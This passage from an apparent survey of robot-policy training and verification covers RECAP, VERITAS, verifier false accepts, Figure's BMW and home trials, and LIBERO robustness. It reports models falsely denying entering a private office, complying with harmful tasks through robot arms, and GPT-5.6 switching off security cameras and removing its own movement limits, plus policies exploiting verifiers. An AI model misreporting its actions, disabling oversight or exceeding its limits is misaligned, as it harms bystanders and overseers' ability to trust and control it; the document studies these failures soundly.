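| 4 | A person takes over and backs the gripper off | −18, −17 | 0 | positive, by rule |
| 5 | The person closes the gripper on the handle | −17, −8 | +8 | positive |
| 6 | The policy resumes and carries the mug | −8, −6.5 | +0.5 | positive |

The first second is labeled negative even though nothing went wrong, because only the better actions get a positive label, and being acceptable is not enough. The retreat in the fourth second gains nothing by itself, but it is labeled positive because RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value function estimates. The policy therefore learns to back off after a miss, and it learns the miss itself only as an example of a "negative" action.

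Amin and colleagues say the rule for corrections is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they add that experts can't guarantee consistent quality. If the person knocks a spoon off the table while rescuing the mug, that movement also becomes a positive example.

### How a label changes behaviour

Suppose the policy picks the mug up by the handle half the time and by the rim half the time. If 60% of the handle grasps and 20% of the rim grasps have positive labels, then 75% of the positive examples are handle grasps (0.30 out of 0.40). A policy that has learned these proportions, and receives "Advantage: positive" as input, will choose the handle about 75% of the time. This is Bayes' rule:

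P(action | positive) = P(action) × P(positive | action) / P(positive)

According to earlier theoretical work, such a shift is guaranteed to improve the policy if the advantages are correct. A setting called β can increase the shift. With β = 2, for example, the handle's share would be 90%. However, high values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

The formula also gives zero probability to any action that neither the policy nor a person has tried, and no label can raise that probability. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP depends on chance variation and human takeovers to discover anything new.

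### Tasks and results

The robot in these tests had two arms and three cameras. The table shows the data collected on it and the results after training.

| Task and time limit | Data collected on the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 s | 300 solo runs in each of two rounds | throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on a button-up shirt, 500 s | 450 solo runs, 287 with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
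| Make a double espresso, 200 s | 414 solo runs, 429 with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a box, 600 s | 600 solo runs and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The baseline is the same VLA after training on demonstrations of the task, so the gains come from the data collected on the robot. But box throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

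Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it combines reliability with speed. If espresso success rose from 80% to 90%, which would halve the failures, throughput at the same pace would rise by about 13%. Most of the doubling in throughput must therefore have come from faster work. Speed and reliability are connected, since most of the remaining box failures were runs that timed out.

On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with two other methods. One gives poor actions less weight instead of labelling them, and the other is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Both did far worse than RECAP and barely improved on the policy trained on demonstrations. However, the comparison covers only one task, and the team had more reason to tune its own method.

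They also tested whether RECAP could remove one fault. They laid a shirt out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 runs, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text says this required no human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction runs for the same experiment, so it's unclear whether the robot learned this from its own runs alone.

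### Who ran the tests

Physical Intelligence developed the method, ran the robots and had human raters judge the results. Wan and colleagues repeat the headline figures in their survey but didn't test them separately. The company's web post and the paper differ in places. In the post, the company claims that espresso success more than doubled, but if failures halved and success ended above 90%, it started above 80% and can't have doubled. The paper describes 13 hours of continuous espresso making, while the post describes a day from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m.

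The partner results that Physical Intelligence published for π0.6 are for the ordinary version, trained without RECAP. In one, the early training included data from Weave, whose robots fold laundry, and this reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. That supports training on data from the job itself, but it doesn't test the advantage labels.

RECAP also takes a lot of human work, because people judge the runs, reset the scene and make the corrections. In a later post, Physical Intelligence describes RECAP as a method for broad improvement with large-scale data collection, and introduces a second method for delicate movements, which needs only minutes or hours of practice.

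### Labels written by people, and planned recoveries

The next model in the series, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), also trains on weaker data with a label attached. According to Wan and colleagues, people write its quality and mistake labels by hand, whereas RECAP computes its label with a value function. A person watching the breakfast robot can mark the missed grasp as a mistake even if the value function would have overlooked it. But labeling each recording by hand takes effort, and annotators can also miss things.

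Both models also let engineers keep poor runs in the training data, with a label, and choose which behaviour to ask for once the robot is working. With filtering, engineers have to decide before training which runs are poor and delete them.

*RaC* (2025), by Hu, Wu and others, concentrates on the corrections. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, describe it as dividing a robot's behaviour into normal execution and recovery, with a person stepping in when the policy enters a failure state. For the breakfast robot, that would mean deliberately collecting examples of returning from a missed grasp to a position where the usual grasp works. RECAP also collects such examples when an expert happens to take over, but they are mixed in with the rest of the run.

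### VERITAS: learning only from successes

Zhang and Shah's own system, VERITAS, needs no human corrections. At the start of a task, a VLM draws a path on the camera image for the gripper to follow. The policy then proposes five action chunks at a time, and the robot executes the one that stays closest to the path. On four real tasks with 50 trials each, this raised average success from about 37% to 58% without any training.

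VERITAS then fine-tunes the policy on the runs that succeeded. In simulation, fine-tuning on 656 such runs raised average success on four tasks by 9.7 percentage points. Most of that gain came from block stacking, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks gained less than four points on average.

On the real robot, Zhang and Shah compared this data with the same number of human demonstrations, from 20 to 100, and found similar results. With 50 examples of putting a carrot on a plate, the policy trained on its own runs succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, and the policy trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 13. Tests of 20 trials could easily miss a true difference of 20 percentage points, so these results show that the robot's own successes are useful but not that they are as good as demonstrations.

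The path-following score is used only to choose between movements. It doesn't measure whether the carrot ended up on the plate, so a separate judgment of success determines what the policy learns from. The main experiments don't include a policy fine-tuned on successes it achieved without the verifier, a comparison that would show how much the verifier improves the training data.

Training only on successful runs is simpler than RECAP because it needs no value function. But if the robot misses a mug twice and gets it on the third try, the run counts as a success, and the policy also learns to copy the misses. RECAP would probably label those misses negative.

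### What a log has to record

All of these methods depend on the execution log. For a failed grasp and its correction, a useful entry needs at least five things:

| Field | Entry for the missed mug | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | images, joint positions and the instruction at the start of the attempt | shows the situation in which the action was good or bad |
| Action | the movements, and which version of the policy chose them | supplies the behaviour to copy or avoid |
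| Verdict | "the gripper is not holding the mug", with the time | provides the outcome from which training computes labels |
| Source of the verdict | a named person, rule or model | lets engineers find and redo verdicts from a faulty verifier |
| Correction | the person's movements, with the moments of takeover and return | separates human actions from the policy's |

RECAP automatically treats human actions as positive examples, so the exact moment of takeover matters. If the logged takeover time is one second too early, the policy's last mistake counts as a human correction, and the policy learns to repeat it.

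If somebody finds an error in the BEHAVIOR-1K log, engineers could use the source of each verdict and the images to judge the doubtful successes again. Without that information, they would have to trust or discard the whole log. The same applies to logs used to train planners and predictors, as in EmbodiedSkills.

### A false accept becomes a training example

A false accept during a run usually spoils one task, but in a training set it teaches the policy to repeat the failure. The share of accepted runs that are failures depends on the policy's success rate as well as the verifier. The earlier verifier passes 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, about 2% of the runs that pass are failures. If it succeeds 30% of the time, a third are. The same verifier therefore produces worse training data for weaker policies, which most need further training.

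Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses of a verifier's score: choosing training data, ranking policies, rewarding a policy during training, and blocking actions while the robot runs. When a verifier sorts a fixed collection of runs, its average accuracy matters most, because nobody produced those runs to exploit its errors. Using the score as a training reward is more demanding, because training moves the policy towards any behaviour the verifier scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

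A loop that repeatedly filters runs and retrains on those that pass has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 5% of the breakfast robot's grasps close behind the handle, where the mug hides the gap. These grasps always fail, but the verifier passes 95% of them. The other grasps succeed 90% of the time, and the verifier passes 87.5% of them. If each new policy copies the mix of grasps that passed, the share that close behind the handle rises from 5% to 5.4% after one round and reaches half after about 36. By then, the verifier's pass rate has risen steadily from 88% to 91%, while real success has fallen from 86% to 45%.

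Training that optimizes more strongly for high scores could reach that point in far fewer rounds. RECAP has some protection because people judge the new runs, and the value function is retrained on their judgments before the next round. The published experiments also stopped after one or two rounds. The reported success rates come from human raters, so errors in the value function couldn't inflate them directly.

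### Evidence from language models and from robots

The controlled evidence that optimisation exploits verifiers comes from language models. Wan and colleagues cite a study that measured how far training can push a language model's reward score before its real quality starts to fall. Another study searched for text that a top-ranked reward model should have rejected but scored very highly. In a third, a weak verifier showed gains during training that an independent panel of judges didn't confirm, and the gap between the two widened as training continued.

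For robots, the survey found plenty of evidence that learned verifiers make mistakes on ordinary runs, but no comparable measurement of how those mistakes grow when a policy trains against the verifier. Developers of robot reward models report how well their own models resist exploitation, but there was no shared test when the survey's search ended in July 2026. The mechanism doesn't depend on text, so there is good reason to expect it in robots, though how quickly it would appear is unknown. Physical trials are slow, which limits how many chances a policy has to find the verifier's mistakes, but training in simulation or generated video removes that limit.

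Retraining a policy also voids the false-alarm guarantee of calibrated detectors such as SAFE, so engineers have to collect new successful runs and reset the threshold. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but they guarantee the error rate only in the long run.

### Testing a verifier that trains a policy

The main remedy that Wan and colleagues propose is a panel of verifiers that play no part in training. At each stage of training, the panel judges the runs that the training verifier passed, and the engineers track the share it rejects. They can also compare the gains:

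transferred gain = (rise in the panel's score) / (rise in the training verifier's score)

If the training verifier's score rises from 60% to 90% and the panel's from 58% to 68%, the ratio is one third, meaning that only a third of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's score. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training score rose. The survey recommends publishing both changes along with the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the training score has hardly changed.

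The ratio is one of nine measurements in the survey's proposed standard. Two others also concern verifiers used as rewards or to block actions. One compares the verifier's error on runs from the start and the end of training, with the same people or rules supplying the true labels. The other is a deliberate search for behaviour that the verifier wrongly accepts. The remaining six apply even to a verifier that only sorts data:

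- the number of independent runs behind each success rate
- false accepts and false rejects, counted separately
- the kind of run tested, such as human-controlled or policy-controlled
- agreement with human labels, and between two human annotators
- how closely the scores match observed success rates
- the change in error on a robot the verifier wasn't trained on

Most of these six use numbers developers have already measured. The deliberate search takes extra work, and the survey found nobody who had run such a search against a learned robot verifier.

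Like the predictors in EmbodiedSkills, the verifiers on a panel help only if they make different mistakes. At least one needs information that the others lack, such as the view from a second camera beside the table, a force reading from the robot's fingers, or what a person sees after walking over to look.

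## Claude models in a simulated robot: when the supervising model misreads or misreports

In some robot systems, one general-purpose model interprets the camera images, chooses the actions and tells the user what happened, with no separate verifier. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tests how Claude models behave when they control a robot. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, or in its fellowship programme, so the company is testing its own products.

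One study tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, each presented both as a written hypothetical and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written form but did much worse in the simulation. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs of another situation, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

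Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, and they warn that the results don't reflect real-world rates. With 100 runs, sampling error alone would put the knife figure between about 22% and 40%. That range applies only to repeats of the same staged scene, so it doesn't estimate how often a household robot would hand a child a knife.

A much lower error rate could still matter. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day.

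### Misreading and misreporting

Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the drop to models failing to understand their environment. That would explain the knife incident if Haiku 5.5 didn't recognise what the robot was carrying or whom it was for. It explains the office incident less well, because a model that recognises it has entered the office has understood enough to give a true answer.

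In 62 of the 100 runs, the robot went in, and the model knew or suspected this but denied it. The robot may have stayed out in some of the other 38, so of the runs in which it went in, the model falsely denied it in at least 62%.

Engineers need to know where the robot went and what the model had worked out before it answered to tell a mistaken denial from a knowingly false one. A simulator records the robot's path exactly, and the most direct evidence of what the model had worked out is whatever it wrote before answering. The notes in this table are invented, and in each case the robot entered the office and the model later denied it.

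| The model's notes during the run | Likely fault | What engineers would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| "I am in the meeting room" | misreading | perception, or the map |
| "This is the private office" | false report | how the model reports |
| "This may be the private office" | false certainty | how the model reports doubt |
| nothing about the room | unclear | first, the logging |

A record of the robot's position would expose all four denials, but it wouldn't show which repair to make.

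The notes are imperfect evidence too. A language model can produce an answer for reasons that never appear in its written reasoning, so the model may have suspected it was in the office even if the notes never mention it. It may also have first thought the room might be the office and then decided it wasn't before somebody asked, in which case its denial was an honest mistake. And "knowing or suspecting" covers two different cases. If the model thought there was a 30% chance it had entered the office and flatly denied it, it overstated its confidence but may have believed its answer.

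So the figure of 62 is better evidence of unreliable reports than of an intention to deceive. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who relies on the robot's account.

### What a written test leaves out

When a written hypothetical mentions a toddler and a knife, the model only has to judge whether to bring the knife to the toddler. A model controlling a robot must also find both in the camera images and keep track of them as the robot moves.

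*Ludi 0.1* (2026), which describes a system for robots that interact with people, makes a similar criticism of ordinary tests for vision-language models. Most of these tests score one answer to one question about one image, but a robot has to keep up an exchange with people while its own actions change the world around it. The Ludi team therefore built simulated homes in which the model uses the same tools and instructions as on the real robot, and only the user is scripted.

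General-purpose models are also weaker at this kind of continuous correction than at writing. In Anthropic's tests with a real robot dog, Claude could position the robot behind a beach ball and knock the ball back towards the start, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People with some practice noticed when the ball went off course and adjusted their next command.

### An independent test with a real robot

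In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without Anthropic's involvement. The researchers, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robot-testing company Robocurve, gave seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google five harmful tasks. The tasks were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a lithium power bank in a pot of water, pour ammonia and bleach into one cup, put a screwdriver in a toaster, and stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll.

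This table gives the share of requests that the models refused on safety grounds. The models and tasks stayed the same, and only the form of the request and the controls changed. The four robot conditions ran in simulation.

| Condition | What the model had to produce | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Text, as a user's question | step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| Text, as a robot's controller | a plan | 84% |
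| Robot, no images | a program that picks up and places objects | 25% |
| Robot, with images | gripper positions | 19% |
| Robot, with images and a list of the objects | gripper positions | 18% |
| Robot, with images | joint angles | 19% |

Six of the models then controlled a real two-armed robot. They refused 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the gripper's position, close to the simulated rate. Three of them also commanded joint angles and refused 41% of those 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its real trials, although it refused every text request.

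The study supports Bhamidipaty and colleagues' conclusion that good behaviour in text is a poor guide to behaviour with a robot. But it measures whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they report honestly afterwards, so it doesn't independently confirm the office result. The cells are small, each task had only one wording, and a Claude model labelled the simulated runs. The researchers labelled the real runs from transcripts and video and got similar results, so the labelling is unlikely to explain the gap.

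The text tests didn't always overstate how safely a model would act with a robot. Both Claude models in the study, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, answered every text request about stabbing the doll. But in an earlier Robocurve experiment with a real robot, Fable 5.1 refused the doll task in all 20 trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Some of the caution came from poor perception. In the later study, the models together refused the doll task 69 times before the robot moved, and 35 of those refusals were because the doll might be a real infant.

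### Would better perception be enough?

The two studies explain the gap differently. Bhamidipaty and colleagues emphasise that the models misunderstand their surroundings. Sun and colleagues argue that safety training in text fails to carry over to action, and that missing information isn't the cause.

The paper's best evidence comes from tests that gave the models a list of objects. As text-only controllers, the models refused 172 of 210 requests to do the burner, toaster and power bank tasks. When they had the same list and controlled the simulated robot, they refused none. Refusals also fell to 25% when the models wrote a program without seeing any images, so misread images can't explain that drop.

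In the transcripts from the real robot, though, the most common problem was that the model misidentified the object and never recognised the danger. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol both described the doll as some kind of bag, and GPT-6 Sol never identified it as a doll.

These findings are compatible if the models can fail at several successive steps. A model that learns what an object is may still fail to predict what will happen to it. Fable 5.1 read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 real trials with gripper control, and attempted to pour in 18 of those 21. In 174 real runs where a model went along with the burner task, no transcript mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mention these dangers in text.

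In three trials, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the object was a doll but still went ahead with the stabbing. Stabbing a doll injures nobody, but the model had refused to do it in every text sample with the same list of objects.

The burner transcripts are hard to interpret for the same reason as the denials about the office. If the model mentions a danger in a transcript, that is good evidence that it recognised the danger, but the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that it overlooked the danger. It is therefore harder to tell whether the model failed to infer a consequence or ignored it than to tell whether it named an object correctly.

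### Instructions, object lists and repeated checks

The object list was the most direct test of whether giving the controlling model more help would fix this, and it did not improve refusals in simulation. It might still reduce other errors, such as bringing the wrong object in response to a harmless request.

The timing of refusals also suggests adding a separate safety check just before each grasp and handover. Of 214 safety refusals on the real robot, only 12 came after the task had begun, usually when a wrist camera showed the object up close. In 11 of those 12, the clue was already readable in the first picture. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models look for harm at the start and rarely again. The added check would force a second look, but these experiments did not test it.

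Such a check would help with the knife because it comes before the handover, when the robot can still stop, whereas checking the model's report afterwards would be too late. The check could let the robot give a toddler an object only if a separate detector has identified it and it is on an approved list. The detector will sometimes reject a harmless toy, but it is acceptable to make the child wait.

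Telling a model that it is in a simulation can also change what it does. A Romanian news report, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), describes an experiment from the forum LessWrong in which five models controlled a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. In one scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker. GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in seven of ten runs when it was told only to deliver the package, and in one of ten when it was also told that this was a simulation.

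If models behave better when they recognise a test, the published failure rates may be too low. Testing them in situations chosen to provoke failures raises the rates. Nobody knows how large either effect is for the Claude experiment, so its figures can't be adjusted to give a failure rate for ordinary use.

### Who should report the outcome?

Suppose the model that controls the breakfast robot mistakes a glass on the counter for the mug in the sink. It will stop looking for the mug and report that the table is clear. The report repeats the original mistake, so it adds no new evidence. If the model has detected that it dropped the mug but reports success anyway, the report is worse than no report. In both cases, a system that relies on the report will accept a failed task as a success (a false accept).

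In the breakfast example, adding a second verifier whose errors are independent of the first's would raise the chance of clearing the table from 79% to 95%, with unlimited retries. This assumes that each verifier passes 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes, as the earlier one did, and that both must agree before the robot moves on. Only 4% of failures would then pass both checks. If the second verifier made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 79%.

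With only one retry, even the independent verifier doesn't help, and the robot clears the table in about 68% of runs with or without it. The second check catches more failures, but it also nearly doubles the false rejects.

A second copy of the controlling model may help with misreporting but not with misreading. Given the same pictures, it will probably misread the glass in the same way. But if it receives only the pictures and the question "Is the mug in the sink?", it has no earlier action of its own to account for, so it might give a true answer where the first copy gave a false one. Neither study tests this. A different model with the same camera view still couldn't see a mug hidden behind the tap.

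The system doesn't need to ask any model about the office. Ludi's robot can drive only to named points on a fixed map. In a design like that, ordinary navigation software could record each destination, and a short program could compare the list with the model's report. Thea and the first version of EmbodiedSkills are similar in that only a checked result can change their record of the task.

Recordings also let other people find errors in the published results. For the earlier Robocurve experiment, the company released logs and video from three cameras for all 300 trials. The data show that 25 trials ended because the arm overheated, and the company had counted 22 of these as failed attempts. Without the overheated trials, Fable 5.1's completion rate on attempted tasks rises from 42.5% to 44.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 61.9% to 64.5%.

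The recorder and the movement limits must run on software that the controlling model has no permission to change. In another scene of the LessWrong experiment, a person was spraying graffiti on the warehouse. In three runs, GPT-5.6 entered a staff-only room, switched off the security cameras and removed the limits on its own movement, though it didn't need to do any of this to deliver the package. If those cameras had been the independent check on its report, there would have been no footage of what happened after it switched them off.

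## Figure's factory and home trials: from benchmark score to service record

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, has reported results from a car factory and from 30 rented homes. In the factory, its robots repeated one job for months. In the homes, a robot running a newer control model did three chores in rooms it had never entered. A prospective buyer would want to know how often the robot fails and how often a person has to step in, and the two reports differ greatly in how much of this information they include.

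### Loading sheet metal at BMW

In 2025, the Figure 02 robot worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. According to BMW Group, it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports the same totals but an 11-month deployment.

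Much of the job stayed the same from one cycle to the next, with each cycle consisting of loading three parts to a tolerance of five millimetres. BMW chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines. Driverless vehicles already brought almost all the material to the line. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Limiting the situations a policy has to handle is a sensible way to make it dependable, but the results then apply mainly to that workstation.

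Figure set targets for three measures:

| Measure | What Figure counted | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | the whole cycle, including loading once the fixture's door opens | 84 seconds, of which 37 for loading |
| Placement accuracy | cycles in which all three parts were loaded correctly | above 99% per shift |
| Interventions | times a person had to pause or reset the robot | zero per shift |

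Neither company says in its account whether the robot met these targets. Figure mentions "every intervention logged", so it presumably has a count of interventions. It reports "minimal" hardware failures, most often in the forearm, but gives no number.

The published totals give a rough estimate of speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or 24 per operating hour. The required cycle time of 84 seconds would allow about 43 per hour. The robot therefore averaged just over half the required pace, although the operating hours may include time spent waiting for the line.

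The 1,250 hours also don't fill ten months. At ten hours per shift, they amount to 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks for one robot. Some of the remaining time probably went on tests outside production. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" at BMW. When Fortune (2025) asked BMW, a spokesman said that only one Figure robot was working in the plant at a time, and that it handled parts "during non-production hours". Two robots had taken part by the end of the pilot, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

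### What 99% means on a production line

The robot moved an average of 72 parts per operating hour. If it placed 99% of them correctly, it would fail about once every 83 minutes. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every 14 hours.

Figure's accuracy target applies to cycles, though, and a cycle with one badly placed part counts as a single failure. The table shows both ways of counting. The last column assumes independent failures and 240 cycles per ten-hour shift.

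| Success rate | Time between failures, if the rate is per part | Time between failures, if the rate is per cycle | Shifts with no failed cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83 minutes | 4.2 hours | 9% |
| 99.9% | 14 hours | 42 hours | 79% |
| 99.99% | 139 hours | 417 hours | 98% |

A robot that loaded correctly in exactly 99% of cycles would average 2.4 failed cycles per shift. To also reach zero interventions, it would have to correct nearly all of those failures without help. The intervention target is therefore much stricter than the accuracy target, unless the robot is good at recovery.

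The consequences of each failure matter too. If a sensor in the fixture detects a crooked part, the robot may lose only the time it takes to try again. If nothing detects it, this false accept may lead the welding robots to join the part in the wrong place, producing a faulty car body.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

If a robot fails each trial independently with probability q, its probability of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. For a failure rate of 1%, this probability drops below 5% at 299 trials. Completing 299 trials without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 failure-free trials. If one trial fails, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

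At 24 cycles per hour, Figure 02 would complete 299 cycles in 12.5 hours and 2,995 in about 125 hours. The roughly 30,000 cycles in the whole pilot would have been enough to measure a failure rate near 1% to within about 0.1 percentage points, so the companies should have the data to publish a precise failure rate.

Researchers who test on real robots rarely have that many trials. The next table shows what some of the tests described earlier could have established, given their size, if the robot had never failed. Every test included failures, so the real results support weaker claims.

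| Trials | A test of this size | Failure rate that a perfect record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | the real two-armed robot in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* | above 14% |
| 50 | each real task in the VERITAS study | above 5.8% |
| 120 | *VLA-Corrector* on a real robot, per condition | above 2.5% |
| 2,500 | Backtrack in simulation, per policy | above 0.12% |

Even a large real-world test can leave a robot's failure rate uncertain. Sunday Robotics, a competitor of Figure, reported that its system folded a garment successfully in 778 of 785 autonomous attempts, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is a success rate of 99.1%, but with only seven failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.8%.

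The formula also treats each trial as an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet. If the robot performs 300 loading cycles in one day, with one batch of parts and the same lighting, a worn fixture next month could still cause a run of failures. It is better to spread the same number of trials over several months.

A large total is weak evidence about the failure rate unless somebody has checked the results. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* describes a livestream in which four of Figure's robots sorted 50,000 packages in nearly 40 hours with "no reported failures". If somebody had inspected every package and found no mistakes, this would put the error rate below about 0.006%. But the phrase may mean only that no robot broke down.

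### Three chores in 30 homes

In September 2026, Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, its newest control model. The company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026), where it had the robot tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds.

Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour. People record their everyday activities with a phone app or wearable cameras, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure then trained a separate policy for each chore. None of the training data came from the 30 test homes or included the toys, towels or bedding used in the test.

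Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the scoring rules, which Figure fixed before the test. A trial earned no partial credit, and any human intervention for safety made it a failure. The company used the same version of each policy in every home. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the counts from Figure's chart:

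| Chore | Needed for success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make the bed | both pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
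| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the total without Index, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.)

These rules are much closer to service conditions than those of most benchmarks. People scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding without restoring a fixed starting position, and late or unsafe runs counted as failures. But the success rate alone doesn't show how many of the 183 failures were dangerous and how many only ran out of time, a difference that would matter a great deal to a household.

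The comparison of policies with and without Index training kept the network design, chore data and scoring the same, so it is good evidence that the training helped. But the policy without Index started from random weights, whereas Helix 02, the previous model, started from a pretrained VLM, as many VLAs do. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much better Index is than a pretrained VLM as a starting point.

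Whole-task scoring also makes the chores hard to compare. If the robot's success with each toy were independent, it would need about a 94% chance of success per toy to clear all 14 in 40% of trials. The same calculation gives 89% per towel. The chore with the lowest score may therefore have the most reliable individual steps. At the published rates, a household that asked for each chore once a day would see about nine failures a week. If the chores were independent, all three would succeed on about one day in six.

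### What the critics dispute

Two other robot developers publicly criticised the result, according to 极客公园's article. Tony Zhao, head of Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, took the numbers as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise, because a system that generalises would work in a new place every time.

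Zhao's point is hard to dispute at 56%. Ensslen's standard combines two questions, because a robot can also fail at a chore it has practised in a familiar room. In Figure's other comparison, which covered one chore, Helix 2.5 used half as much data for the chore and matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 policy trained on data from the test site, according to Infobae. If that comparison is fair, many of the failures come from the difficulty of the chore itself, and training in each home wouldn't remove them.

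The Sunday result can't settle the argument between the companies. Each Sunday trial involved a single garment, whereas each towel trial in Figure's test required folding four towels in a row. At Sunday's 99.1% success rate, four folds in a row would succeed about 96% of the time, still far above Figure's 62%, but the fabrics, settings and rules for success may also have differed.

Figure argues that more data will raise the score. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and their error in predicting recorded actions fell steadily. The results from the smaller models accurately predicted the error of the largest. But nobody can yet work out from this trend in prediction error how much data it would take for a robot to make 99% of the beds.

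The company reported all of these numbers itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they haven't been independently peer reviewed. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes. If the trials used half their time limits on average, all 420 would total about 35 hours, so viewers can't check the success count from that video.

### Why 98% on LIBERO can collapse

Most robot demonstrations use policies tuned to particular tasks in particular settings, and Epoch AI warns against assuming that a skill transfers unless somebody has shown that it does. On the LIBERO benchmark, for example, some policies now succeed in more than 98% of ordinary runs, which leaves little room to tell them apart. In a suite of 500 runs, 98% and 99% differ by only five runs, which could easily be due to chance.

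LIBERO test runs also use the same tasks, objects, camera position and wording as the training data, and the objects start in nearly the same places. A policy can therefore score well by learning one movement for each scene. In many tasks the first image is enough to identify what the robot should do, so the policy doesn't need the instruction.

Two studies from 2025 changed these conditions on purpose. *LIBERO-PRO*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, varied the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Policies that scored above 90% on the ordinary test fell to as low as 0%. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and some moved the same way when the instruction was nonsense.

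*LIBERO-Plus* varied seven conditions, including lighting, background and sensor noise. Changes to the camera position and the robot's starting pose reduced success the most, in some cases from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction did little harm, but further tests indicated that this was because policies often ignored the instruction altogether. Such a policy will do the wrong task when a person asks for a different object in a familiar scene.

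Newer policies still lose points when the scene changes, though fewer than older ones. In the 2026 tests of *VLA-Corrector*, moving the target by ten centimetres lowered π0.5's score by about 15 points. People move mugs further than that at home every day. The ordinary score also excludes trials that start from an existing failure, and LIBERO-Recover results on such trials were far lower.

### How well simulation predicts real results

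A simulator can still be useful if it ranks policies in the right order. SimplerEnv, one of the simulators used to test SAFE, comes from *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether simulators can do this. The researchers matched the simulated images and arm movements to those of real robots, ran the same policies in both settings, and found that the simulated and real results were strongly correlated.

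Success rates in simulation and on a real robot can be strongly correlated and still differ widely. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in simulation and 30%, 40% and 50% on a real robot. The correlation is perfect, but anyone who promised customers the simulated rates would overstate each policy's real rate by 30 percentage points.

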